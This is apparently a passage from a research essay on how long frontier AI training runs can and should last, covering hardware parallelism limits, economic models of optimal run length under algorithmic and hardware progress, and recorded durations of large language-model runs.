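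Between the cliff and the wall, compute grows only slightly faster than the length of the run. If utilization falls with the cube root of the number of chips, as Erdil and Schneider-Joseph roughly expect when bandwidth is the bottleneck, compute grows as length^1.2 × chips^0.8. This is arithmetic from their formulas, and it accounts for longer runs training larger models, which split into more pieces of useful size. Doubling the length then multiplies the compute by 2.3, and using ten times as many chips multiplies it by 6.3. Doubling the length quadruples the compute only at the wall, where extra chips add nothing.

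### How the growth of batches changes the square law

The square law assumes a constant ratio of batch size to layers, for which Erdil and Schneider-Joseph give weak evidence. In the models that Hoffmann and colleagues trained, the number of layers grew as parameters^0.27, or about compute^0.135. Erdil and Schneider-Joseph assume that batch size grows as compute^(1/6), based on a theoretical argument that the critical batch size rises as the loss approaches its minimum. At these rates, the ratio is nearly constant, growing only as about compute^0.03.

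If batches can grow faster than that, a longer run gains a third time, because its larger token count also permits larger batches and so more work per step. In the formula that Erdil and Schneider-Joseph derive for this case, both limits grow as

length^(2 ÷ (1 − 2α)),

where α is the exponent for the batch minus the exponent for the layers. The table applies the formula to the measured rates of batch growth, converted from tokens to compute where necessary.

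| Batch grows as | Basis | Limits grow as | Effect of tripling the run |
|---|---|---|---|
| constant | no growth | length^1.57 | 5.6 times |
| compute^0.167 | Erdil and Schneider-Joseph's assumption | length^2.14 | 10 times |
| compute^0.192 | Bergsma and colleagues | length^2.25 | 12 times |
| compute^0.235 | Zhang and colleagues | length^2.5 | 16 times |
| compute^0.283 | Schaipp, on Li and colleagues' runs | length^2.84 | 23 times |
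| compute^0.327 | DeepSeek | length^3.25 | 35 times |

All the measured rates are higher than Erdil and Schneider-Joseph assume, so in this respect the square law, under which tripling a run's length makes the largest feasible run nine times as large, probably understates the value of a longer run.

Batch growth also greatly raises the limits. With Zhang and colleagues' rate, the three-month cliff in the simulation moves from 2×10^28 to about 3×10^30 FLOP, according to Epoch AI. With DeepSeek's, it moves to 3×10^33. The latency wall rises to as much as 3×10^36 FLOP, and a run of that size would take more energy than the world uses in a year. Erdil and Schneider-Joseph call the DeepSeek case rather optimistic, partly because many of the models behind it were trained on more text than was optimal for their size. The DeepSeek case also extrapolates a fit on small models over many orders of magnitude.

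The batch sizes developers now use are a more modest reason to think the baseline is too low. The simple formulas assume 4 million tokens for 100 layers, or 40,000 tokens per layer. Llama 3's batch size reached 16 million tokens with about a hundred layers, which is four times as many tokens per layer. This raises both limits sixteenfold and puts the three-month cliff at about 3×10^29 FLOP. If an optimizer such as Muon really allows batches twice as large, it would raise the limits by another factor of four.

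Overtraining reduces the largest feasible run. The cliff and the wall are both inversely proportional to the number of tokens per parameter, so a developer who uses 200 tokens per parameter instead of 20 reaches them with a run a tenth as large. That would cancel most of the gain from Llama 3's larger batches.

### Faster networks and newer chips

Erdil and Schneider-Joseph ran their simulation with several kinds of improved hardware. In one case, they assumed that NVLink, which connects the chips within an Nvidia server and is much faster than the network between servers, connected the whole cluster. In another, they divided all minimum times by ten, which they think may be the largest reduction possible without a fundamentally different technology.

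| Hardware | Cliff for a three-month run (FLOP) |
|---|---|
| H100s in servers of eight | 2×10^28 |
| Minimum times cut tenfold | 1×10^29 |
| NVLink between all chips | 4×10^29 |
| NVLink between all chips and minimum times cut tenfold | 5×10^31 |
| Unlimited network bandwidth and minimum times cut tenfold | 9×10^31 |

Either improvement alone moves the cliff by a factor of 5 to 20, because the other bottleneck soon takes over. Both together move it by a factor of 2,500. A tenfold cut in minimum times would also raise the latency wall a hundredfold, but Epoch AI notes that these times have improved more slowly since 2017 than any other relevant property of the hardware.

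Network bandwidth has changed more since the simulation. Nvidia now sells racks in which NVLink connects 72 chips instead of 8. The simulation doesn't include such racks, but it gives an upper bound on the benefit of a larger NVLink network for H100s. Even if NVLink connected the whole cluster, the three-month cliff would be at 4×10^29 FLOP.

A rack of 72 chips should provide much of the benefit of a cluster-wide fast network. In the simple formulas, the cliff rises with the square of the number of chips in each fast network, if the chips are otherwise unchanged. Nine times as many chips would therefore raise it 81-fold, to 1.6×10^30 FLOP. That is more than the simulation allows even for a cluster-wide network, which suggests that with racks of this size, minimum times are a bigger constraint than bandwidth between racks.

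The chips in the new racks also do arithmetic faster, and that lowers the cliff. When bandwidth is the bottleneck, the formulas make the cliff proportional to

(network bandwidth)^4 × (memory bandwidth)² ÷ (chip speed)^4.

A chip with twice the arithmetic speed and the same bandwidth would have a cliff 16 times lower. This is why the A100, which is older and slower than the H100, has a slightly higher cliff, at 3×10^28 FLOP. The faster chip still finishes no later than the slower one, but it is idle for more of the time. If network bandwidth, memory bandwidth and arithmetic speed all double, the cliff rises fourfold.

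A reasonable guess for the largest three-month run on current racks is therefore around 10^29 FLOP with Erdil and Schneider-Joseph's baseline batches, and more with larger ones. *Throughput Optimization as a Strategic Lever in Large-Scale AI Systems* (2026) still cites the original three-month limits of 2×10^28 and 2×10^31 FLOP, without revising them for newer hardware.

### A lower estimate of the latency wall

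In its report on scaling to 2030, Epoch AI calculated the latency wall from less favourable hardware assumptions. It assumed four consecutive multiplications per layer instead of two, each taking 13.7 microseconds instead of 9. One layer then takes at least 110 microseconds per step, about three times as long as in Erdil and Schneider-Joseph's calculation. The number of layers also grows with the model, to about 900 at the wall. However, Epoch AI assumed batches of 60 million tokens, a rumoured figure for GPT-4.

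These differences mostly cancel out. For a nine-month run, the report gets a model with 700 trillion parameters and a wall of 6×10^31 FLOP, which is a third of the figure in the table above.

That calculation leaves out delays between servers. In the usual tree-shaped network, each doubling of the number of servers combining their results adds 10 microseconds to every exchange. For a cluster of 300 million H100s, Epoch AI puts the minimum at 50 microseconds per multiplication, which lowers the nine-month wall to 7×10^30 FLOP, about 1/25 of the value in the table. Its range is 3×10^30 to 10^32 FLOP when it lets the batch grow with the cube root of model size and allows for uncertainty in the inputs.

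A delay that grows with the size of the cluster also weakens the square law, because a longer run at the limit uses more chips. The effect is small, since ten times as many servers add only about 33 microseconds to each exchange. Developers could avoid it by connecting servers directly to each other or by building larger servers. Meta modified Nvidia's communication software for training Llama 3.1 and says this saves tens of microseconds.

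### Losses in real clusters

Erdil and Schneider-Joseph expect real runs to do worse than their model, which mostly ignores the layout of the network and assumes that chips always work at a constant rate. *When Scaling Fails* (2026) supports this expectation, reporting that training jobs often speed up well on a small number of servers and then level off as more are added. The cause is often the way traffic spreads over the network and overlaps with computation, which peak bandwidth figures don't show.

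The developers of Apertus, a 70-billion-parameter model, had a similar experience. *An Engineering Journey Training Large Language Models at Scale on Alps* (2026) reports that their software exchanged gradients in many small messages. Each message took a fixed minimum time, and together these times slowed the run even though the network had bandwidth to spare. Combining the messages into fewer, larger ones helped. After this and other fixes, the run kept about 80% of its efficiency on 4,096 chips.

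For a model of that size, Erdil and Schneider-Joseph's formula puts the cliff at about 14,000 H100s, with their standard batch size and number of layers. Apertus lost a fifth of its efficiency with less than a third as many chips. The comparison is rough because the batch, layers and hardware all differ, but it suggests that the formula overestimates how well real clusters scale, and that minimum times can slow a run well before they set a hard limit. The Apertus fixes also show that software can recover part of the loss.

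Neither limit accounts for chip failures. Epoch AI's *Hardware failures won't limit AI scaling* uses an average failure rate of one per 50,000 hours for an H100. At that rate, a chip would fail about every 70 seconds in a cluster of 2.6 million. If the developer had to reload the model from slow storage each time, the run would hardly advance. Epoch AI concludes that keeping backup copies in the chips' own memory solves this, and that training could scale beyond millions of chips. Erdil and Schneider-Joseph also expect failures to be manageable, though not trivial.

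### The limits compared with today's runs

The largest training run Epoch AI has estimated is xAI's Grok 4, at about 5×10^26 FLOP. That is a fortieth of the three-month cliff on H100s and far below the latency wall. By the square law, the shortest run of that size without serious losses would take about two weeks, on 400,000 H100s at peak speed. A run of the same size lasting ten days would be above the cliff, though the latency wall would allow it in as little as 11 hours.

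Grok 4 held the record for training compute in September 2025, when RAND Forecasting Initiative's *Will a U.S. or non-U.S. entity train an artificial intelligence model* (2025) asked forecasters whether anyone would reach 10^27 FLOP before June 2027. Larger runs may well have taken place since. Developers often keep these figures secret, and outside estimates can be little more than guesses. Epoch AI estimates 1.5×10^26 FLOP for Claude Opus 4, with a probable range of 5×10^25 to 2×10^26, and labels the estimate speculative.

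Epoch AI finds that the compute of the largest language-model runs has grown about fivefold a year since 2020. If that growth continued after September 2025, the largest run would now be around 3×10^27 FLOP. That is well below the three-month cliff, but the run would need to last at least five weeks on H100s to avoid serious losses. On unchanged hardware, the minimum length grows with the square root of the run's compute, so each further year of fivefold growth would slightly more than double it.

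Very long runs meet other limits before data movement slows them much, or at about the same size. Epoch AI's report on scaling to 2030 estimates that the supply of power and chips will allow a run of about 2×10^29 FLOP by then. That is close to the nine-month cliff on H100s and below the nine-month cliff on hardware with faster networks. A run of that size would also need about 800 trillion tokens, while Epoch AI estimates that the indexed web contains about 500 trillion tokens of text. A developer who trains for nine months is therefore at least as likely to run short of electricity, chips or text as to lose much to data movement. A developer who has to finish in a month reaches the cliff on H100s at about a ninetieth of that size.

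## Economic models: how long a run should last

The hardware limits favour very long runs, while progress in chips and training methods favours a late start. Economic models balance these two effects.

### The deadline model

In the simplest model by Sevilla and colleagues, a developer has a fixed budget and needs a finished model by a set date. The developer buys chips on the day training starts and uses them until the deadline. The price-performance of chips, meaning the compute per second that a dollar buys, grows at a continuous yearly rate g. Chips from L years before the deadline are therefore only e^(−gL) times as good as chips from the last day, but they run for L years. The compute of the run is proportional to

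L × e^(−gL).

Starting slightly earlier adds compute at the relative rate 1/L, because the chips run for longer. It also costs compute at the rate g, because the chips are older. The two rates are equal when

L = 1/g.

A developer planning a run shorter than 1/g would gain by starting earlier, and one planning a longer run would gain by starting later. The best run therefore lasts 1/g, which is 1.44 times as long as price-performance takes to double. The budget and the speed of today's chips don't affect this length, because they multiply the compute by the same factor for every start date. If the deadline is less than 1/g away, the developer should start at once.

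The same limit applies to someone who has no deadline but wants a result of a given size as soon as possible. Gottbrath, Bailin and colleagues worked this out in *The Effects of Moore's Law and Slacking on Large Computations* (1999) for scientists deciding when to buy a computer. They assumed that computing power per dollar doubles every 18 months, which makes 1/g equal to 26 months. A calculation that would take less than 26 months on today's computers finishes earliest if it starts today. A longer one finishes earliest if it starts when a new computer can do it in 26 months. A calculation that would take 41.2 months today should start after a year, and will then finish about three months sooner than if it started today.

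### Hardware, algorithms and rising budgets

For hardware alone, Sevilla and colleagues used a doubling time of 2.46 years, which gives g = 0.28 and a best run length of 3.6 years.

Progress in algorithms shortens the best run. In the model by Sevilla and colleagues, the developer chooses a training method at the start and keeps it, so a later start gives the whole run a better method. The growth rates of hardware and algorithms therefore add. For algorithms, they used a 44-fold improvement over seven years, or g = 0.54. That estimate came from image recognition, not language models, and they called it the biggest uncertainty in their results.

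The compute used in large training runs doubled every 6.3 months, much faster than chips improved, and Sevilla and colleagues attributed the difference to growing budgets. A developer who has to buy all the chips at the start can therefore also get a bigger budget by waiting.

| What improves over time | Can the developer add chips during the run? | Best length |
|---|---|---|
| Hardware | No | 3.6 years |
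| Hardware and algorithms | No | 1.2 years |
| Hardware and budget | No | 9.1 months |
| Hardware, algorithms and budget | No | 6.5 months |
| Hardware and budget | Yes | 3.6 years |
| Hardware, algorithms and budget | Yes | 10.2 months |

In the last two rows, the developer spends all the available money at the start and then buys more chips as the budget grows. Without progress in algorithms, the best length is 3.6 years, the same as with a constant budget. Budget growth is no longer a reason to delay the run, because the developer can still spend the new money after the run starts.

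Sevilla and colleagues added the last row in May 2026. Until then, they had given 1.2 years as the limit for developers who can add chips during a run. The new figure is shorter because chips added later must use the method chosen at the start. Delaying the start by a month loses a month of work from the chips the developer already has, but it lets those chips and all later ones use a better method.

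(Their introduction and conclusion still mention limits of under 3 months and of 2.5 months. Those are left over from an arithmetic error, and the corrected figure is the 6.5 months in the table.)

### The 2025 update

The nine-month limit that Epoch AI now gives comes from putting its newer rates of progress, 3-fold a year for algorithms and 1.35-fold for hardware, into the same model:

L = 1 ÷ (ln 3 + ln 1.35) = 0.71 years, or 8.6 months.

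Epoch AI's confidence interval runs from 6.1 to 14.2 months. *A Theory of Training Profit-Optimal LLMs* (2026) still takes the rates of 3 and 1.37 from Epoch AI's dashboard, along with fivefold yearly growth in training compute.

Epoch AI left rising budgets out of the update because developers can now add new chips during a run. That is a good reason if only hardware improves, but the May 2026 case shows that rising budgets still shorten the best run when the method is fixed at the start. If training compute grows fivefold a year, with 1.4-fold of that from longer runs and 1.35-fold from better chips, budgets grow about 2.6-fold. At these rates, the May 2026 formula gives a best length of about 6.7 months.

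For an actor who will train only on chips it already has, only progress in algorithms affects the best run length. *GATE* (2025), an economic model of AI automation, makes the same distinction between existing and new chips. If algorithms improve threefold a year, the best length is 1 ÷ ln 3 = 0.91 years, or 10.9 months. The developer in the earlier example, who had two years and waited for one before training for one, got within 1% of the best possible result.

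### How fast algorithms improve

The best length is only as reliable as the estimate of algorithmic progress. The threefold figure comes from a 2024 study by Ho, Besiroglu and others of 231 language models from 2012 to 2023. According to *Efficiency vs Capability in the Intelligence Explosion* (2026), the study found that the pretraining compute needed for a given performance halved every 8.4 months, with a 95% confidence interval of 4.5 to 14.3 months. For a fixed stock of chips, that implies a best length of 12 months, with a range of 6.5 to 21 months.

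Other estimates are close to this. *The Price of Progress* (2025) finds that the price of running a model that reaches a given benchmark score fell five- to tenfold a year. Restricting the data to open models and removing the fall in hardware prices leaves about threefold progress a year from algorithms. This is progress in running models, which may differ from progress in training them. *The nature of LLM algorithmic progress (v2)* (2026) quotes a 2025 guess of about fourfold by Dario Amodei, the head of Anthropic. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* (2026) gives a range of two- to sixfold.

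Studies of more recent models find faster progress. Ho, Denain and colleagues (2025), in *A Rosetta Stone for AI Benchmarks*, combined the scores of 179 models on 38 benchmarks into a single scale of capability. They estimated the effect of compute alone by comparing Llama models within each of three generations, since Meta's models of the same generation share their data and methods. On average, capability rose by 0.168 for each unit increase in the natural logarithm of compute. Among the best models, capability at constant compute rose by 0.297 a year. Matching a year's gain through compute alone would take e^(0.297/0.168), or about 6, times as much compute.

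With 6-fold progress, the best run length for a developer who buys chips is 5.7 months. But the 6-fold figure depends heavily on which Llama models set the scale. Llama 2 gives 4-fold progress, which would make the best length 7.1 months, and Llama 3.1 gives 20-fold, which would make it 3.6 months. Ho and colleagues were suspicious of the Llama 3.1 result but had no strong reason to exclude it.

The highest estimate of algorithmic progress comes from *Catch-Up Algorithmic Progress Might Actually be 60× per Year* (2025), by the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), a Berkeley nonprofit. The paper tracks the smallest amount of training compute that had reached each level of a benchmark index between 2023 and 2025. The compute needed fell by a median of 16-fold a year across levels, and by a weighted average of about 60-fold. With 16-fold progress, the best run length falls to 3.9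 months.

These rates range from twofold to 30,000-fold across capability levels. In the discussion of *Catch-Up Algorithmic Progress Might Actually be 60× per Year*, a critic took this spread as a sign that the method is unreliable. The author reran the analysis without two models that the critic considered inefficiently trained. The weighted average fell from 57-fold to 44-fold, and the median stayed at 16-fold.

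A bigger problem for the deadline model is that the study measures how quickly other developers catch up with a capability that someone has already reached. Those developers can train on the stronger model's output, and they know the capability is possible. An actor trying to train the world's strongest model has neither advantage, so the catch-up rate probably overstates what it would gain by waiting.

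Epoch AI's *The least understood driver of AI progress* estimates the overall rate at about 10-fold a year, with an 80% range from 2 to 50, and warns that this best guess could change from day to day. The estimate includes progress in post-training, the stage after pretraining in which developers teach a model to follow instructions and reason. This also makes it too high for choosing a start date, because developers can adopt new post-training methods when pretraining ends and don't need to delay pretraining to benefit from them.

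### Progress that comes from larger runs

Evidence also suggests that the usual estimates of algorithmic progress are too high for an actor whose compute isn't growing. In *On the Origin of Algorithmic Progress in AI*, Gundlach, Fogelson and colleagues tried to account for the 22,000-fold gain in efficiency that earlier work had found between 2012 and 2023. They removed important innovations from a model one at a time and measured how much more compute it then needed. At small scale, these innovations accounted for less than a tenfold gain. Other innovations, taken from the literature, accounted for less than another tenfold.

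Most of the remaining gain came from innovations that help more as runs get larger. The more important was the move from an older design called the LSTM to the transformer, the design behind current language models. A modern transformer needed 6.3 times less compute than an LSTM at 10^15 FLOP, and 26 times less at 3×10^16 FLOP. The other was Hoffmann and colleagues' finding that parameters and tokens should grow in equal proportion. According to *On the Origin of Algorithmic Progress in AI*, progress may therefore have followed the growth of compute more closely than the passage of time.

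If that's right, an actor with a fixed stock of chips doesn't get part of the measured progress by waiting, because its next run will be no larger than one it could start today. An actor that has just gathered many chips can get that part immediately by training a bigger model with existing methods. *What if automating AI R&D triggers an intelligence explosion?* (2026) makes the related point that researchers' efforts and compute grew together, so it is hard to tell how much each contributed.

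However, the experiments only weakly support such a large claim. They used at most 10^18 FLOP, and the results for real models come from extrapolating five orders of magnitude. The experiments also didn't test improvements in data or post-training.

A more direct measure of progress at constant scale comes from a public competition to train a small language model to a set loss as quickly as possible. The model has about 124 million active parameters, and all contestants use eight H100s and the same text. Gundlach, in *Measuring the Dark Energy of AI Progress*, estimates that training efficiency at this scale grew about 1.6-fold a year between 2019 and 2026. Adding a rough allowance for better data and better use of data raises the estimate to 2.2-fold a year. Some of the competition's tricks probably don't work for large models, and methods that help only large models would not appear in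 its results.

The table gives the best length for each estimate. The third column assumes that the developer buys chips whose price-performance grows 1.35-fold a year.

| Yearly gain from algorithms | Source | Best length when buying chips (months) | Best length with a fixed stock (months) |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1.6-fold | Gundlach, same data and model size | 15.6 | 25.5 |
| 2.2-fold | Gundlach, with better data | 11.0 | 15.2 |
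| 3-fold | Epoch AI, 2025 update | 8.6 | 10.9 |
| 6-fold | Ho and colleagues | 5.7 | 6.7 |
| 10-fold | Epoch AI, best guess with post-training | 4.6 | 5.2 |
| 16-fold | MIRI, median | 3.9 | 4.3 |
| 60-fold | MIRI, weighted average | 2.7 | 2.9 |

The rows from 1.6-fold to 6-fold seem the most relevant to an actor training at the frontier on a fixed stock of chips. The higher figures include gains from catching up and from post-training, which give such an actor little reason to delay pretraining. Threefold is a reasonable central guess, but the best length could be anywhere from about 7 months to 2 years.

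### What the wrong length costs

Choosing the wrong length costs less than this wide range might suggest. A run that lasts x times the best length gets

x × e^(1 − x)

of the effective compute of the best run.

| Length, relative to the best | Effective compute, relative to the best |
|---|---|
| 1/4 | 53% |
| 1/2 | 82% |
| 3/4 | 96% |
| 1 | 100% |
| 1.5 | 91% |
| 2 | 74% |
| 3 | 41% |

If the best length is 8.6 months, any run between about 5 and 13 months gets at least 90% of the maximum effective compute. Halving the best length reduces effective compute by 18%, a loss that threefold yearly progress in algorithms makes up in about two months.

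A run that is too long loses more effective compute than one that is too short by the same factor. If a developer trains for 8.6 months because it expects threefold progress, but progress turns out to be 16-fold, it gets 66% of the effective compute it could have had. If it instead expects 16-fold progress and trains for 3.9 months, but progress turns out to be threefold, it gets 78%. A developer that can't tell which estimate is right should therefore lean toward the shorter run.

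This flatness weakens one of Sevilla and colleagues' arguments. They argue that competition makes the model apply even to developers who don't work to a deadline. Many labs start runs at different times, and in any given quarter the lab that releases the model with the most compute will be the one whose run was closest to the best length. But a lab that trains for half the best length falls only 18% behind, and labs' budgets can easily differ by more than that. Competition would discourage three-year runs much more reliably than four-month ones.

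### Chips that arrive in jumps and keep their value

The model assumes that hardware improves smoothly, but new generations of AI chips come out every one or two years, so a developer who delays a run by three months will usually find the same chips on sale. Sevilla and colleagues still expect their conclusions to roughly hold, though the best run length would sometimes change by a few months. Epoch AI repeated this view in its update.

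A simple example supports them. Suppose price-performance jumps 1.82-fold every two years, which averages 1.35-fold a year, while algorithms improve smoothly at threefold a year. Between jumps, the only gain from waiting comes from better algorithms, so the best run lasts 10.9 months. If new chips come out between 2.9 and 10.9 months before the deadline, the developer should wait for them and start on the day they arrive. If they come out less than 2.9 months before the deadline, the developer should ignore them. The best length is 10.9 months for about two thirds of possible deadlines and shorter for the rest. Run length still has an upper limit, which is two or three months longer than under smooth progress.

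A more serious problem is that the model charges the full purchase price of the chips to a single run, so a developer who buys late gets little use out of the money. In reality, chips keep much of their value after a run, and the developer can use them for something else or sell them. In *The rising costs of training frontier AI models* (2024), chips lose about 28% of their value in a year, and the cost of a run is only the value its chips lose during the run.

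If a run's cost is the value its chips lose during it, developers have no reason to make the run long. A chip loses about 2.7% of its value in a month of use, so using ten times as many chips for one month costs about as much as a year-long run. The shorter run would get nearly as much compute, and it could start eleven months later with better chips and methods. But the developer would still have to raise the full purchase price and find other work for a huge number of chips as soon as the run ended.

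Sevilla and colleagues present 1/g as an upper limit, not a prediction of what developers will do, and these objections mostly do not undermine that limit. The best run is shorter if chips keep their value, or if the developer wants to release a model early or worries that a long run will fail. According to Sevilla and colleagues, uncertainty about future progress also favors shorter runs, because it is a reason not to tie up money in long projects. A run much longer than 1/g is justified only if something makes its last few months worth more than the model assumes, as a parallelism ceiling does.

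### Why a ceiling rules out very short runs

In the deadline model, a renter would also gain from a late, very short run if there were no ceiling. A renter pays for chip-hours, so a given sum buys the same amount of compute however long the run lasts, and effective compute falls with the run's length L in proportion to e^(−gL). At Epoch AI's rates of progress, a one-week run just before the deadline would have about 2.6 times the effective compute of an 8.6-month run at the same rental cost.

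Adding chips can shorten a large run only up to a limit. Min modelled how much a developer can shorten a run this way while keeping the batch size the same. For a 1.5-billion-parameter model, eight times as many chips shortened the run by a factor of 2.7. For a 70-billion-parameter model, the projected factor was 3.75, and splitting the model over still more chips gave no further gain.

With eight times as many chips, a run of the larger model that would normally last 90 days would take 24 days, but the renter would pay for 2.1 times as much chip time. Starting 66 days later gains only about 29% from better chips and algorithms, which is far too little to offset the extra chip time. Progress would have to be much faster than almost any current estimate to make the delay worthwhile. A larger batch could shorten the run further, but beyond the critical batch size that also uses extra compute.

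### The best length under a ceiling

Sevilla and colleagues' model can take account of a ceiling with one change. The following result is a new calculation, not one of theirs. They assume that compute is proportional to the length of the run. Suppose instead that the largest run an actor can complete in time L grows as L^p. Its effective compute at the deadline is then proportional to

L^p × e^(−gL).

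Making the run 1% longer now adds p% to the compute, so the relative gain from extra time is p/L instead of 1/L. The cost of starting earlier is still g. The two are equal when

L = p/g.

If one run can use a fixed stock of chips without loss, compute grows in direct proportion to time, so p = 1. With algorithms improving threefold a year, the best length is then 10.9 months, as before. At the square-law ceiling from the hardware models, p = 2 and the best length doubles to about 22 months. A higher p also raises the limit on run length for an actor that wants a model of a given size as soon as possible. Such an actor should start at once if it can finish within p/g, and otherwise wait until it can.

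The table gives the best run length in months for several values of p. The last two values use the measured rates of batch growth at which the ceilings rise faster than under the square law.

| How feasible compute grows | p | Algorithms 1.6-fold a year | 3-fold | 10-fold |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Fixed stock below the cliff | 1 | 26 | 11 | 5 |
| Fixed stock between cliff and wall | 1.2 | 31 | 13 | 6 |
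| Square law | 2 | 51 | 22 | 10 |
| Batches grow as Zhang and colleagues found | 2.5 | 64 | 27 | 13 |
| Batches grow as DeepSeek found | 3.25 | 83 | 35 | 17 |

The choice of length also matters more when p is higher, because the share of the maximum effective compute that a run achieves is the earlier formula raised to the power p. With p = 2, a run half the best length achieves 68% of the maximum, and a run twice the best length achieves 54%.

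### Who is actually at the ceiling

Very few actors would have enough chips for the 22-month result to apply. Under the square law, with Erdil and Schneider-Joseph's baseline, a run can use about 860,000 H100s for each month it lasts, so an 11-month run can use about 9 million. An actor with fewer chips than that can use all of them in an 11-month run, so the ceiling doesn't limit it at that length and its best run still lasts 11 months.

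An actor that has 9 to 19 million H100s and wants to keep utilization high should train for just long enough to use them all. It should train for the full 22 months only if it has more than about 19 million. With batches as large as Llama 3's, these chip counts would be 16 times higher.

Even an actor with that many chips could instead use all of them and accept that they will often be idle. Between the utilization cliff and the latency wall, compute grows roughly as length^1.2 for a given number of chips, which makes the best length about 13 months. The square law makes sense for an actor that leaves surplus chips out of the run, perhaps to use them for other valuable work. It also applies at the latency wall, but reaching the wall takes vastly more chips.

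So the ceiling is a stronger argument against very short runs than for very long ones. An actor with 9 million H100s would lose much more from a one-month run than the deadline model implies, but the ceiling gives it no reason to train for longer than 11 months.

### Assumptions that could change the result

The formula p/g assumes that the developer can't adopt better methods during the run. A developer that can adopt some of them loses less by starting early. Suppose it can adopt half of the threefold yearly progress as it appears, while the other half has to be in place from the start. With p = 1, the best length then rises from 10.9 to about 15 months. If the developer could adopt every improvement during the run with no drawback, it would have no reason to wait.

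The formula also assumes steady progress. If the rate changes, g should be the rate around the start date, because that determines how much another month of waiting would gain. According to Zvi's *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027*, METR, an organisation that evaluates AI models, investigated Anthropic and found that capabilities had advanced about twice as fast since October 2025 as in the preceding year and a half, with a range of 1.3 to 3 times. It also found that AI doing AI research was probably responsible for most of the acceleration. If g has doubled, the best run length has halved, and threefold yearly progress has become ninefold. But capabilities also depend on compute, so they could advance twice as fast without algorithms improving twice as fast.

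Effective compute is also a simplification, because multiplying compute by algorithmic efficiency assumes that a new method saves the same proportion of compute in runs of every size. *The Economics of Recursive Self-Improvement* (2026) cites evidence that progress is faster at frontier scale than at small scale. If future methods help very large runs most, an actor planning such a run gains more from waiting than the small competition models suggest, and its best run is shorter.

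Algorithms might also raise the ceiling. An optimizer that works with larger batches, or software that moves data more efficiently, lets a later run use more chips of the same kind. For an actor at the ceiling, the ceiling's growth rate adds to g. If the ceiling rose by 50% a year on existing hardware, the best length at p = 2 would fall from 22 to 16 months.

Finally, the model leaves out the value of anything the chips could do before the run begins. An actor with a fixed stock of chips can use them while it waits to serve customers, run experiments or train smaller models. The more this work is worth, the later the large run should start. But an actor that doesn't trust forecasts of algorithmic progress, or expects to lose access to its chips, has reason to start early even if the formula gives a later start.

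## Records of actual runs: how long they last and how developers decide

Developers keep their runs much shorter than the economic models allow. The largest runs with a recorded length took about three months, while the limits in the models are 8.6 months for a developer that buys chips and 10.9 months for one that uses chips it already has.

### How fast runs have lengthened

Emberson and Edelman (2025), in *Frontier training runs will likely stop getting longer by around 2027*, estimated how fast training runs for the largest language models have lengthened. They used the 38 models in Epoch AI's database that were released after 2020, ranked among the five largest by training compute at release, and had an estimated run length. Run length grew 1.4-fold a year (90% confidence interval 1.3 to 1.5), a rate that doubles it about every two years.

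They then calculated when the trend would reach the nine-month limit from the model by Sevilla and colleagues. The median estimate is May 2027. The 90% range, which reflects uncertainty in both the trend and the limit, runs from August 2025 to September 2029.

Run length has grown more slowly among AI models in general. *The length of time spent training notable models is growing* (Emberson, 2024) covers notable models of every kind since 2010, except those fine-tuned from an existing model. Their training time has grown 1.2-fold a year, doubling every 3.8 years. The group includes many models that need little compute, such as a 2025 weather model that trained for three days. Their developers have no reason to train for months, so the rate for the largest language models is more relevant here.

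Longer runs have contributed a good deal to the growth of training compute. Epoch AI split that growth since 2018 into three factors.

| Factor | Yearly growth | 10th to 90th percentile | Share of compute growth |
|---|---|---|---|
| Number of chips | 1.69-fold | 1.50 to 1.91 | 41% |
| Length of run | 1.53-fold | 1.37 to 1.71 | 33% |
| Speed of each chip | 1.41-fold | 1.36 to 1.48 | 27% |

The shares come from the logarithms of the growth rates, because the factors multiply. Run length grows faster here than in Emberson and Edelman's estimate, which starts later and covers fewer models per year. Utilization may also have risen by about 10% a year, but Epoch AI left it out because only 22 models had figures for it.

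If runs stopped getting longer and the other two factors kept growing, compute would grow 2.4-fold a year instead of 3.6-fold. Developers could make up the difference by increasing the number of chips 2.6-fold a year instead of 1.7-fold. Emberson and Edelman suggest developers might do this by building clusters faster or spreading one run over several clusters.

### The largest runs have stayed at about three months

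Epoch AI also publishes a table of individual run lengths, which ends in July 2025. The rows below include every run from that table above 10^25 FLOP, and the earlier language models that set a record for compute from 2020 on.

| Model | Published | Training compute (FLOP) | Days |
|---|---|---|---|
| Meena | January 2020 | 1.1×10^23 | 30 |
| GPT-3 | May 2020 | 3.1×10^23 | 15 |
| Megatron-Turing NLG | October 2021 | 8.6×10^23 | 32 |
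| PaLM | April 2022 | 2.5×10^24 | 64 |
| GPT-4 | March 2023 | 2.1×10^25 | 95 |
| Gemini 1.0 Ultra | December 2023 | 5.0×10^25 | 100 |
| Mistral Large | February 2024 | 1.1×10^25 | 104 |
| Nemotron-4 340B | June 2024 | 1.8×10^25 | 92 |
| Llama 3.1 405B | July 2024 | 3.8×10^25 | 89 |
| Grok 3 | February 2025 | 3.5×10^26 | 90 |

From Meena to GPT-4, run length grew about 1.4-fold a year, the same rate as in Emberson and Edelman's fit. After GPT-4 it stopped growing. Grok 3 used 17 times as much compute as GPT-4 but trained for five fewer days, so more and faster chips account for all of the increase. Compute still grew 4.3-fold a year between these two models, which suggests that developers can sustain that rate for at least a couple of years without longer runs.

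If training runs are on a trend to last 8.6 months by May 2027, they should have lasted about two months when GPT-4 came out and about four when Grok 3 did, and they should last about seven by November 2026. A more cautious projection starts from Grok 3's 90 days. If run length grows 1.4-fold a year from there, it reaches the 8.6-month limit in spring 2028. If it grows 1.2-fold a year, it reaches the limit at the end of 2030.

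Six runs is a small sample, and the round figures of 90 and 100 days may be estimates. Developers of the largest closed models since Grok 3 may also have trained them for longer. Epoch AI's *Trends in AI*, updated in November 2026, still lists longer training among three sources of compute growth, but doesn't give a new figure for run length. So the plateau is clear from early 2023 to early 2025, but the trend since then is uncertain.

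The same update gives 1.49-fold yearly growth in chip performance per dollar since 2023, while the nine-month calculation used 1.35-fold. The newer rate lowers the limit from 8.6 months to 8.0, so Emberson and Edelman's trend would reach it two or three months earlier.

Some smaller runs took much longer than three months. The longest in the table was OpenAI Five, a 2019 system that learned to play a video game over 296 days. DreamerV3, another game-playing system, took 272 days but averaged under 10^13 FLOP per second, a rate that a single chip can reach. The longest language model run was Falcon-180B's, at 180 days.

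### Newer runs with published lengths

Three developers of open models have published run lengths since the date when the table ends. All three runs were shorter than Grok 3's and used far less compute.

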